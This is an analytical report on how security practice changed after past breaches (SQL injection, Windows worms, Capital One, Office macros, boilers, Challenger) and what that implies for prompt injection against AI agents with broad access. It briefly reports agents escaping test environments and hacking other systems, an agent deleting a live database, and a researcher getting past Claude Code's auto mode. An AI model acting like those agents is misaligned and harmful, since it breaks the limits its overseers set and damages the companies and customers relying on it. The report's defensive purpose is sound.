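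Windows became common on connected computers in the second half of the 1990s. In July 2001, the worm Code Red infected about 359,000 machines in less than a day through a flaw in Microsoft's web server. Microsoft had published a patch a month earlier, but Windows 2000 Server installed the web server by default, so some owners didn't know they were running it. Estimates of the cost exceeded $2 billion, although they relied on guesses about clean-up time and lost work.

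Bill Gates sent his Trustworthy Computing memo to Microsoft's staff on 15 January 2002. He told them to fix security problems rather than add features when they had to choose between the two. Microsoft then halted most work on Windows for about two months while its developers took security training and reviewed existing code.

Two of the worst worms, Slammer and Blaster, came the year after the memo. Worms became much less of a problem after August 2004, when a large update to Windows XP turned on the built-in firewall, which blocks unsolicited incoming connections. Windows XP had included a firewall since 2001, but few people used it because it was off by default.

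Flaws in the code remained. Vu and Nguyen found that reports of buffer overflows declined slowly and then rose again in 2015 and 2016. In 2017, the WannaCry worm spread to more than 200,000 computers through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Firewalls helped by keeping attackers from reaching many flaws, much as giving a model fewer tools limits what an attacker can do by manipulating it.

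### Capital One

The closest parallel to an agent with excess access is a 2019 breach at the American bank Capital One, which didn't involve a language model. The bank kept its data in Amazon's cloud, where each program runs under a *role*, a set of privileges that the customer defines. One of these programs was a firewall meant to filter attacks out of the bank's web traffic.

In March 2019, Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, got Capital One's firewall to pass on a request to Amazon's metadata service, an internal address where cloud servers collect temporary keys for their roles. The service returned the keys for the firewall's role, which let Thompson list more than 700 stores of data and copy their contents, including credit card applications. The breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. Capital One learned of it in July, when an outsider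 emailed the bank a tip.

A firewall has no obvious need to read credit card applications. If its role had covered only its own settings and logs, the same trick would have given the attacker working keys but almost no customer data. Amazon told Senator Ron Wyden that the permissions were probably broader than Capital One had intended. It later gave much the same defence for the interruption linked to Kiro. The bank paid an $80 million penalty to its regulator and agreed to a $190 million settlement with customers. The total of $270 million is about $2.50 for each person affected, excluding the bank's own investigation and security work.

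The weakness was publicly known by 2014, when Andrés Riancho showed at the Black Hat security conference how to steal keys from the metadata service. In November 2019, eight months after the breach, Amazon released a version of the service that requires an extra step, which a tricked firewall usually can't perform. Customers had to opt in, and Amazon made the new version the default only in stages, in 2023 and 2024.

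In 2023, Amazon also began blocking public access to new data stores by default. This prevents customers from accidentally leaving files open to the whole internet, but it would not have stopped Thompson, who had valid keys. Neither default limits what a role can access, so a customer can still give a firewall, or an agent, permission to read everything. In 2026, Unit 42 took an agent's credentials from Google's equivalent of the Amazon service Thompson took keys from, which shows that the old attack works on agents with little change.

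### Office macros

A macro is a small program stored in a document to automate a task, such as updating a spreadsheet's totals every month. Word and Excel were already common in offices in 1995, when a macro virus called Concept spread from one Word document to another and did little harm. In March 1999, another macro virus, Melissa, mailed itself to the first 50 people in each victim's address book and overwhelmed companies' mail servers. Its author admitted to causing more than $80 million of damage.

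For years, Office relied mainly on warnings that users could dismiss. Attackers wrote documents that told readers to click "Enable Content" to see an invoice, and many did, just as most testers of Claude Code approved a dangerous command. From about 2014, criminals used macros heavily to install programs that stole bank logins or locked files for ransom.

Microsoft gave administrators a way to block macros in files from the internet in 2016, but left it off by default. It announced in February 2022 that it would make blocking the default, began the change in April, withdrew it in July after complaints, and resumed it later that month. Microsoft delayed because finance departments had built years of work on macros, and the software had difficulty distinguishing harmless macros from harmful ones.

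Attackers quickly moved away from macros once they knew the default was coming. The security company Proofpoint saw the use of macros in attacks fall by about two-thirds between October 2021 and June 2022. Attackers turned to other kinds of file, so safety improved less than that fall suggests. Even so, the new setting closed off one of the easiest routes into an office computer, and Microsoft could have made the change years earlier.

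### Steam boilers

In *High-pressure steam engines and computer software* (1994), Nancy Leveson compared the spread of software into dangerous machinery with the spread of high-pressure steam in the nineteenth century. High-pressure engines were smaller and more powerful than James Watt's, but Watt thought them too dangerous. An engine built by the Cornish inventor Richard Trevithick exploded in 1803 and killed several people.

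High-pressure engines became common on American steamboats in the 1810s and 1820s. Engineers soon learned much more about how steam drives a piston than about why boilers burst. In 1830, an explosion on the Helen McGregor near Memphis killed 50 or more people. An 1848 government estimate put the total since 1816 at 233 explosions and about 2,500 deaths.

In 1838, Congress required steamboat inspections but gave inspectors no clear standard to apply, and explosions continued. A second law, in 1852, limited boiler pressure on passenger steamboats and required boiler tests and licences for engineers. Deaths fell, but the Sultana still exploded in 1865, killing more than a thousand people.

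Owners had weak reasons to act earlier, because passengers and crew suffered most of the harm. The victims of a data leak are in a similar position. But a burst boiler is an accident with no attacker, so it is more like an agent accidentally deleting a database than like prompt injection.

Leveson attributed the small number of computer-related accidents up to the early 1990s to engineers' restraint in letting computers control dangerous equipment. She expected that restraint to weaken as the benefits became clearer. Pilot programs and human approval may likewise partly explain why there have been few major breaches involving agents so far, and companies are now dropping both.

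### Smartphones

Smartphone makers restricted programs much earlier in the life of their platforms than Microsoft did with Windows. On a Windows computer in the 2000s, a game could usually open any file its user could open. When Apple opened its App Store in July 2008, it confined each app to its own storage, and Google's Android did much the same when it launched that autumn. Both companies knew about the malware on Windows, and a worm called Cabir had already spread between Nokia phones in 2004.

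No attack like Code Red or WannaCry has spread widely through iPhones or Android phones. In 2018, Google reported that fewer than 0.1% of Android devices that got apps only from its own store had a potentially harmful app. Google had an incentive to report a low figure, but an outbreak on the scale of the Windows worms would have been hard to hide.

Isolation is probably a major reason that ransomware did enormous damage to office computers during the 2010s but remained a minor problem on phones, even though the same criminals could attack both. But phone makers also reviewed apps before selling them and could remove bad ones remotely, and phones had better protection against buffer overflows from the start. Office computers held more valuable files and ran much older software. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference was due to isolation.

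Even after phones isolated apps from one another, some apps still had more access than they needed. Until 2012, any iPhone app could read the owner's whole address book without asking, and several popular ones uploaded it. Until 2015, anyone installing an Android app had to accept every permission it requested or do without the app. Apple and Google were therefore better at preventing worms and mass deletion than at stopping apps from quietly collecting data.

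An agent is harder to isolate than a phone app. A game doesn't need the phone owner's mail, but an office assistant has to move information between mail, files and the finance department. Until 2014, Apple gave iPhone apps few ways to exchange data directly, a restriction that would make most office agents useless. A company can still copy part of the approach by giving each department its own agent, so that one misled by a stranger's sales enquiry can't open payroll.

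### The length of the delays

The table sets out the dates. Those for adoption are rough, and there is no exact date for safe web frameworks.

| Technology | Weakness public | Technology common | First very costly breach | Safe default or rule | From public weakness to breach | From breach to default or rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL databases behind websites | 1998 | About 2002 | 2007, Heartland | About 2010, frameworks | 9 years | About 3 years |
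| Windows on networks | 1988 | About 1995 | 2001, Code Red | 2004, firewall on | 13 years | 3 years |
| Cloud roles and keys | 2014 | About 2015 | 2019, Capital One | 2023–24, safer metadata service | 5 years | 4 to 5 years |
| Office macros | 1995 | By 1995 | 1999, Melissa | 2022, macros from the internet blocked | 4 years | 23 years |
| Steamboat boilers | 1803 | About 1820 | 1830, Helen McGregor | 1852, federal law | 27 years | 22 years |
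| Smartphone apps | 2004 | About 2012 | None comparable | 2008, isolated apps | None | Default came first |

The time between a weakness becoming public and a costly breach varies from 4 to 27 years. The time between wide adoption and the breach varies less, from about 4 to 10 years, with a median of 5. This makes sense because attackers have little to steal when few people use a technology. It also fits what Cross said about SQL injection, which became expensive when criminals found a way to exploit it on a large scale.

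Prompt injection got its name in 2022, and companies began using agents widely in about 2025 or 2026. A gap of 4 to 10 years after adoption would put the first very costly breach between 2029 and 2036. This is a poor forecast because it assumes that such a breach will happen, but it does show that a few years without one are normal. Heartland's customers were safe from SQL injection for nearly nine years after Forristal's article, but that did not mean the weakness was harmless.

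In three of the cases, web developers, Microsoft and Amazon had safer defaults in place within five years of the breach. Safer defaults for macros and boilers took more than twenty years. Blocking macros broke things that customers relied on, and boiler owners could leave others to bear the harm. Language model agents raise both problems, because removing an agent's excess access a year after launch also breaks things that customers rely on, and a company that leaks customers' data can leave them to bear the harm.

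Elovici and Rokach (2014), in *Reaction to New Security Threat Class*, measured a different delay, the time from the first report of a threat to the first patent application for a defence. They studied five threats, including SQL injection, and concluded that industry takes one to six years to react, but their table gives 17 years for phishing, from 1987 to 2004, and two to six years for the others. Patents are also a poor measure of protection. The first patent they found for SQL injection dates from 2004, but prepared statements, which prevent it, had been available for years, and the hard part was getting developers to use them. They found no reliable data on damage, so they couldn't say whether faster reactions reduced losses.

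### Why the cases prove less than they seem to

People remember these technologies because they led to disasters, but other well-known weaknesses did not. In 2014, researchers showed that reading a memory chip in a certain pattern can change data stored nearby, a flaw called Rowhammer. In 2018, others disclosed Spectre, a flaw in nearly every modern processor. Both flaws are hard to fix completely and affect an enormous number of machines, but neither is known to have caused a major breach. Attackers had easier options, and sceptics explain the shortage of thefts by prompt injection the same way.

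Estimating a probability from these cases would require a list of every widely used technology with a serious, publicly known weakness, including the ones that nobody writes about. No one has made such a list. Five disasters would mean a rate of 50% if there were 10 such technologies, but only 5% if there were 100.

Six technologies would be too few to estimate reliably how common disasters are, even if they had been picked at random. If five of the six had disasters, the true share of technologies with disasters could still be as low as 42%, by the same 5% standard used for the prompt injection tests.

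The dates also depend on what counts as very costly. Heartland is the usual landmark for SQL injection, but there were earlier large cases. In 2002, a programmer found that the website of the clothing company Guess was vulnerable to SQL injection, which exposed more than 200,000 customers' card details. In 2004, intruders used SQL injection against CardSystems Solutions, another payment processor, and put about 40 million cards at risk. The gap after Forristal's article is about three, six or nine years, depending on the case. The US Department of Justice indictment also lists SQL injection attacks on 7-Eleven and a company related to the supermarket chain Hannaford before the one on Heartland.

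For agents, too, the date of the first very costly breach depends on what counts as an AI breach. If the theft of Drift's tokens counts, the first came in 2025, only three years after prompt injection got its name. A very costly breach in which a model misused its own privileges has not happened yet.

### How language models differ

The most worrying difference is that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, has no complete fix. In 2023, the NCSC suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). By December 2025, David C had come to think that it might be worse than SQL injection.

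Agents may also give an intruder more access. SQL injection usually exposed the database behind one website, and the thieves at Heartland needed months of further work and custom software to reach the card data. An assistant connected to mail, files and customer records may already have access to everything a thief wants and a tool for sending it out.

On the other hand, SQL injection flaws were spread over millions of websites, each with its own code, and each site's developers had to find and fix them themselves. Most companies' agents run on models from a few makers. When OpenAI or Anthropic trains a model to resist more attacks, every customer who moves to it is better protected without changing any code. Microsoft was in a similar position in 2004, and its firewall reached hundreds of millions of computers.

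Prompt injection is also harder to automate than SQL injection. A program testing websites for SQL injection could see from the reply whether an attack had worked, then repeat it until it had copied the whole database. A stranger who emails the office assistant usually gets no reply and can't tell whether the model ignored his instructions, the company blocked the message or nobody asked for a summary. Criminals could get around this by practising on their own copy of the same assistant, as OpenAI's automated attackers do in testing.

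A mistake in one shop's website exposed only that shop. Language models come from just a few makers, so text that manipulates a popular model could work at thousands of companies on the same day.

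## How breaches change what organisations do

Web developers, Microsoft and Amazon adopted safer defaults only after costly breaches, although the weaknesses had been public for years. Companies that use agents have had warnings too. Sociologists and psychologists have studied why people who know about a danger carry on as before, and some of the best-known work is about the American space shuttle.

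### Normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were built in sections, and rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints. On several early flights, gas burned away some of the rubber. Engineers examined the damage and concluded that enough rubber remained, and the shuttle flew again. Before Challenger's launch on a cold morning in January 1986, some engineers warned that the seals might not work at that temperature. Managers overruled them because of schedule pressure and a history of successful launches despite the erosion, according to the U.S. Army's *When Cutting Corners Becomes the Norm*. A seal failed, and all seven people on board died.

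The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in her 1996 book on the Challenger launch that the managers had not knowingly risked the crew's lives. Each time a shuttle returned safely with damaged seals, a little more damage seemed acceptable, until damage that the design was meant to rule out seemed routine. She used the term *normalisation of deviance* for the way breaking a safety rule comes to seem normal because nothing bad has followed.

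Those safe returns were weak evidence of safety. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger's last launch, but by the 5% standard used for the prompt injection tests, that record is compatible with a chance of disaster of up to 12% per flight.

Johann Rehberger, the researcher who later got past Claude Code's auto mode, applied Vaughan's idea to AI in a 2025 essay. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes his argument that companies treat a model's output as reliable even though the model will not always follow instructions, especially when an attacker is involved. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so they relax or drop human review. Rehberger writes that they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security."

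JumpCloud's survey found that organisations were dropping human review of high-risk AI actions, which fits normalisation of deviance. But models also became much harder to mislead during 2026, and Anthropic's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. A company that replaces human review with a more effective check isn't lowering its standards. Normalisation of deviance better explains cases where a company drops the review and puts nothing in its place.

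Companies are less able to detect near misses than NASA was. NASA's engineers could recover the boosters after a flight and measure the burned rubber. If the office assistant ignores one planted instruction and nearly follows another, nobody at the company is likely to find out about either.

### How people react to a near miss

A *near miss* is a failure or disclosed flaw that could have caused serious harm but did not. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) tested what people learn from near misses. Students and NASA staff and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failed one, or one that only luck had saved. They gave the lucky manager about the same ratings as the successful one.

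In further experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier course of action. Everyone saw the same data on how often failures happened, but only some also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. Those who read it took more risk. The danger felt smaller to them, though they did not necessarily think failure was less likely.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. People who see it as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger next time and take more risk, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened take more precautions.

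Customers usually hear about a flaw in an agent in the first of these ways. A researcher demonstrates a theft, and the vendor fixes the flaw and announces that there is no sign anyone used it. Judging by the experiments, many customers will then feel safer and leave their agents' access as it is, or widen it. They might react differently if the vendor told each of them how many confidential files its own assistant could have sent out before the fix.

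Nobody has tested this prediction on companies. In the experiments, individuals made hypothetical decisions, whereas a company may have a security team responsible for such risks. Most customers also don't know about a flaw until it is disclosed, and the disclosure should raise their estimate of the risk if they had assumed the product was safe. CoreView found that two-thirds of enterprises had delayed or cancelled Copilot deployments over data exposure, which suggests that warnings have some effect even without victims, at least before a company depends on the product.

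### Learning from failed launches

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai compared learning from failure with learning from success in *Failing to Learn?* (2010). They chose rocket launches because the outcome is clear and failures are common enough to study. Their data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 (about one in eleven) failed. They used a statistical model to estimate how an organisation's past successes and failures affected the chance that its next launch would fail.

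Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later, while past successes helped little. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from a failure after one year, but only 34% of what they had learned from a success. If those rates stayed constant, organisations would lose half of what they learned from a failure in about six years, and half of what they learned from a success in about eight months.

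Desai illustrates the difference with two shuttle flights, described in the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). A piece of insulating foam broke off during a launch of Atlantis in 2002 and damaged a booster. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little to follow up on the damage. Foam broke off again when Columbia launched in January 2003, and the damage destroyed the shuttle and killed its crew of seven. The investigation recommended 29 changes.

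The launch data may exaggerate how well organisations learn, because programmes that kept failing could lose their funding, leaving mostly improved programmes in the later data. *Learning from Digital Failures?* (2020) warns that studies which infer learning from an organisation's past failures alone can get the wrong answer if they specify their models badly. Researchers who interview managers are also more sceptical. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* says that, judging by such fieldwork, "almost any result on learning from failure is surprising."

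If the finding carries over to agents, companies should learn faster from deletions than from leaks. When an agent deletes a live database, the failure is as obvious as a rocket explosion, and PocketOS knew about its deletion almost at once. A company may never find out that its customer list has leaked, and so learn nothing from it.

### Security spending before and after a breach

Hospitals provide some evidence on whether security spending is better made before a breach or after one. In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, Kwon and Johnson (2014) classed spending as proactive if it came before a breach and reactive if it came in response to one. Their data covered 2,386 American hospitals and other healthcare organisations from 2005 to 2009, according to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*. They estimated how each kind of spending changed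 hospitals' rate of security failures.

In a version of the analysis that priced each hospital's security products in dollars, an extra unit of proactive spending was associated with a 4% lower failure rate, while an extra unit of reactive spending was associated with a rate only 0.2% lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Johnson concludes in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* that hospitals should "stop chasing the past".

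These numbers don't fully support that conclusion. The estimate for reactive spending is imprecise. If the two estimates are independent and both kinds of spending worked equally well, a gap this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Hospitals that spend early may also be better run in other ways, although Kwon and Johnson tried to correct for this.

Legal pressure weakened the benefit of proactive spending. An extra unit of it was associated with a failure rate about 1% lower where a law applied, compared with 4% lower where none did. Hospitals may have bought what the law required without working out which threats they faced. However, the laws were associated with much lower failure rates among hospitals that spent little, so they may still have done more good than harm.

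A more recent study, *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026), found larger changes after an attack. It compared 102 American organisations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 similar ones that did not. For each organisation, it counted how many of five basic security functions were covered by at least one product: identifying risks, protecting systems, detecting attacks, responding to them and recovering from them.

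| Group | Functions covered in 2018 | Functions covered in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 1.54 | 2.42 |
| Not attacked | 1.51 | 1.93 |

The attacked organisations added about half a function more than the others. They also added more products in four core categories, including software for managing identities and access. But at least two years after the attack, they still covered fewer than half of the five functions on average. Those that bought access-management software may not have used it to remove permissions. Many of the organisations in Oso's analysis presumably had such software, yet their workers used only 4% of their permissions.

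Companies also respond to breaches by hiring. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2022) matched breaches with job advertisements and found that a breached company became about two percentage points more likely to advertise a cybersecurity job. The effect was strongest three months after the announcement. The probability of advertising for lawyers or public relations staff rose by about the same amount. The new security jobs suggested that companies were more interested in detecting attacks than in preventing them. When a breach attracted a lot of news coverage and online searches, companies shifted their hiring towards security, but most breaches attract little attention.

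*Learning from Digital Failures?* followed 8,760 listed American companies from 2005 to 2016 to find which responses to a breach prevented another. After a breach, companies were more likely to replace their chief technology officer and to sell subsidiaries unrelated to their main business. Selling subsidiaries reduced the risk of another breach, but replacing the technology chief made no significant difference. A sale is a drastic way to reduce what an intruder can reach, because it leaves the company with fewer systems and less data to protect. Replacing an executive may leave all the old permissions in place.

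### Other companies' breaches and disclosure laws

A breach at one company can also prompt its peers to act. Ashraf (2022), in *The Role of Peer Events in Corporate Governance: Evidence from Data Breaches*, studied unbreached companies whose peers had suffered breaches. These companies later reported fewer serious weaknesses in their internal controls, even when only IT-related weaknesses were counted, and were more likely to have a cybersecurity expert in top management.

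Internal controls here are mainly the checks that keep a company's accounts accurate, so fewer weaknesses in them do not necessarily mean safer customer data. The finding still matters for agents because it suggests that one widely reported breach could improve practice at many companies. That would require the victim to disclose what went wrong.

Since 2002, American states have passed laws requiring companies to tell people when their data leaks. Lawmakers hoped the prospect of bad publicity would make companies invest in security. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) tested this with data on the website software of 213,810 companies. Because old server software often has known holes, its age is a rough measure of how careful a company is.

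California passed the first such law. To isolate its effect, Murciano-Goroff looked at businesses with local customers, such as restaurants, shops and clinics, since a restaurant in Ohio would hold few Californians' data. He compared how the age of these businesses' server software changed in California and elsewhere. Among the roughly 14,000 that used Apache, the most popular server software, the software was 19.4 months old on average. The law made the Californian businesses' software about ten days (0.33 months) newer.

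That is a 1.7% improvement. Other ways of handling missing data give estimates of up to 2.7%, and businesses with more than 250 employees improved by up to 7.9%. There was no detectable effect among users of Microsoft's server software, although the data for that software showed only major version changes.

Murciano-Goroff's data also give an idea of how much security ten days might buy. In his model of which companies suffered a publicised hack, the odds rise with the software's age raised to the power 0.17. Software that is 1.7% newer therefore goes with odds about 0.3% lower, and the 7.9% improvement at larger businesses with odds about 1.4% lower. (The paper reads the same estimate as an 18.5% rise in the odds for each extra month, but that figure applies to software about 2.7 times as old.)

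The laws may have had larger effects on parts of security other than server software. Murciano-Goroff cites a study that found 6.1% less identity theft after states adopted them, and another that found more encryption in states whose laws exempted lost data that was encrypted. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* reports that companies became more likely to increase their cybersecurity investment. The encryption result suggests that a law has more effect when it rewards a particular precaution. A legislature could do the same for agents, for example by reducing penalties for companies that can show they had restricted an agent's access.

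A warning had a more visible effect than the law in the same data. In July 2002, the announcement of a security bug in Apache led many companies to install the latest version, and the average age of their software dropped sharply. Murciano-Goroff had to start his analysis after that month to avoid confusing the announcement's effect with the law's. The announcement described a specific flaw, and the remedy was a free update. A warning that agents have too much access is harder to act on, because each company has to work out which permissions to remove.

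### Plans to spend more

In IBM's follow-on survey, the threat of AI-enabled attacks seems to have motivated more organisations to spend on security than their own breaches had. In May 2026, the Ponemon Institute went back to the 602 breached organisations in its annual study, and 456 answered. Of these, 85% planned to increase security spending after learning what advanced AI models could do in cyberattacks. In the original study, 64% planned to spend more after their own breach.

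The gap between 85% and 64% may be much smaller than it looks. Only 356 of the 456 organisations that answered had heard of the recent reports about such models, and it is unclear whether the 85% refers to all 456 or only to those 356. If it refers to the 356, about 303 organisations planned to spend more, which is 66% of all 456 and almost the same as the 64%.

Every organisation in the survey had also suffered a breach within about 14 months, so none was acting on foresight alone. News of the new models may have reinforced a lesson they had just learned, or given security teams a better argument for money they already wanted.

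These are also intentions, and nobody has yet checked how many of the organisations spent more. The news was about attackers using AI, which is a different risk from an organisation's own agents. Some of the new money could even increase agents' access. More than half of the organisations already used agents to detect and contain threats, and an agent that can shut down a compromised account needs considerable privileges.

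### What companies changed after incidents with agents

The changes that companies made after the incidents and demonstrations of 2025 and 2026 are easier to judge than their plans.

| Company | What prompted the change | What it changed | Was access narrowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | The interruption linked to Kiro | Required a colleague's review for access to live systems | Partly, since one person can no longer use it alone |
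| Vercel | Theft of customers' keys and settings | Stronger defaults for customers' settings, a security overview and an easier activity log | Yes for stored secrets; the rest is monitoring |
| Meta | Theft of about 20,000 Instagram accounts | Fixed the check on email addresses | Yes, for the reset tool |
| Google | Unit 42's demonstration on Vertex AI | Changed how agents deploy and advised customers to supply narrower accounts | Mainly for customers who follow the advice |
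| Anthropic | A researcher's demonstration | Stopped Claude from following links on pages it had opened | Yes, for every customer |

Amazon acted even though, by its own account, the interruption had little impact. Its rule addresses the lack of approval that let the engineers' change go ahead. The review will work only if colleagues examine the changes closely, and experience with Claude Code's permission requests suggests they may stop doing so if they have to approve dozens a day.

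Vercel's stronger defaults should leave fewer secrets that an intruder can read, even for customers who never look at their settings. But the theft began when an employee gave an outside AI tool broad access to a work account. Vercel advised administrators at other organisations to check whether anyone had connected that tool, but its list of product improvements includes no new limit on what its own employees can connect. It may have added one privately.

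At Meta, the fix belonged in the ordinary software that carries out password resets, where no wording of a request can get around it. Meta could also have staff review difficult account recoveries. That would slow down an attacker who wants thousands of accounts, but staff can be tricked in the same way. Criminals already get into companies by impersonating employees to the help desk.

Several of these fixes narrowed access, and two followed demonstrations with no known victims. Most of the fixes were to the vendor's own product or systems, where the vendor can make one change for everyone. None of them removes the office assistant's access to the old customer export.

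### Pressure from customers and insurers

Disclosure laws are supposed to work partly because customers will leave a company that loses their data. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested this after a large breach at an American retailer and found no evidence that its revenue fell. Bana and colleagues describe similar results from other research. After a breach at a matchmaking website, where exposure could be very embarrassing, users used the site less and deleted photos, but only for a short time. Investors barely react either, and listed companies typically lose about 0.3% of their value, briefly.

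Business customers have more power because they can disconnect a product or refuse to renew a contract. After the Drift thefts, though, the most urgent job was to replace stolen keys, as Cloudflare did. Replacing a key shuts out the thief, but the new key has the same privileges as the old one unless someone reduces them.

Insurers could require companies to limit their language models' access as a condition of cover, but the best-known change so far is that some insurers want to stop covering the risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI tools, including agents, from some business policies. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions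 for general liability policies. A company's separate cyber policy may still cover a breach.

An AI exclusion gives the company a stronger reason to remove an agent's permissions. Suppose an insurer would have paid a fifth of any loss, roughly the share that Heartland recovered. In the earlier worked example, the company's own share of an average breach would then be $4 million instead of $5 million. At a breach rate of 4%, by the same formula, a year's delay in adding controls would cost the company $90,000. If the insurer excludes AI, the company's loss from a breach rises by a quarter, but the cost of delay rises by about a third, to $120,600, because the company pays the full price of the controls either way. The exclusion will only influence managers who read it, and a discount for restricted access would probably get more attention.

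### Pressure from regulators

Regulators have begun to investigate AI companies. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly this month. Agents from both companies had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

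So far, the American inquiry has produced demands for documents and testimony, and the European one has not formally begun. Neither has led to a public order narrowing any agent's access. Both concern the companies that make the models, so they are unlikely to affect an employer that lets its assistant read every shared file, unless they lead to new rules or to safer defaults in the products it buys.

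Rules can also produce paperwork without much security. Kwon and Johnson (2013), in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, studied 243 hospitals and found that compliance had no effect on actual security in those with mature security operations. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) distinguish hospitals that adopt security measures in substance from those that adopt them largely for show, a difference that affects how much the hospitals benefit. A company could comply with a rule on agents by writing a policy and appointing a committee while leaving every permission in place. A regulator could make that harder by asking for a list of what each agent can open and what it has opened in the past 90 days.

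### Whether it takes a disaster

Willison has worried that nobody will care about prompt injection until it causes harm that makes headlines. Safer defaults came late to Windows and Amazon's cloud, which gives his worry some support. The launch data suggest that organisations learn much more from failures than from successes.

But companies and lawmakers have sometimes acted without a disaster of their own. Apple isolated iPhone apps from the day its App Store opened, although it could learn from what had happened with Windows. Apache's users installed an update after a warning. Google and Anthropic changed their products after researchers demonstrated attacks, and Amazon added a review after an interruption that few people noticed.

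California's disclosure law followed a modest breach that affected state legislators. Murciano-Goroff recounts that hackers broke into a data centre holding sensitive information about state officials, and that its managers told nobody affected for two months. The Senate then quickly passed the bill with no votes against it.

In most of these cases, one organisation could make the change for everybody, or a fix was ready to install. It is therefore too strong to say that vendors of agents will change only after a disaster. This is more plausible for their customers, who have to find excess access in their own files and accounts and may annoy their staff by removing it.

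A disaster might not fix the problem for long either. NASA lost Challenger after getting used to damaged seals, and 17 years later it lost Columbia after getting used to falling foam. If an organisation keeps 89% of what it learned from a failure from one year to the next, about 14% is left after 17 years. Organisations may also learn too narrow a lesson. After a large theft by prompt injection, many companies would probably buy better filters, which would not stop an agent from deleting a database by mistake.

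Desai advises organisations to study small failures and near misses instead of waiting for large ones. The office assistant's employer could do this with the harmless instructions it plants to test the assistant. If the assistant follows one, the security team could list every file it could have sent to a stranger and show the list to the managers who approved its access. Once they saw the customer export on the list, they would find it hard to dismiss the test as a disaster that did not occur.
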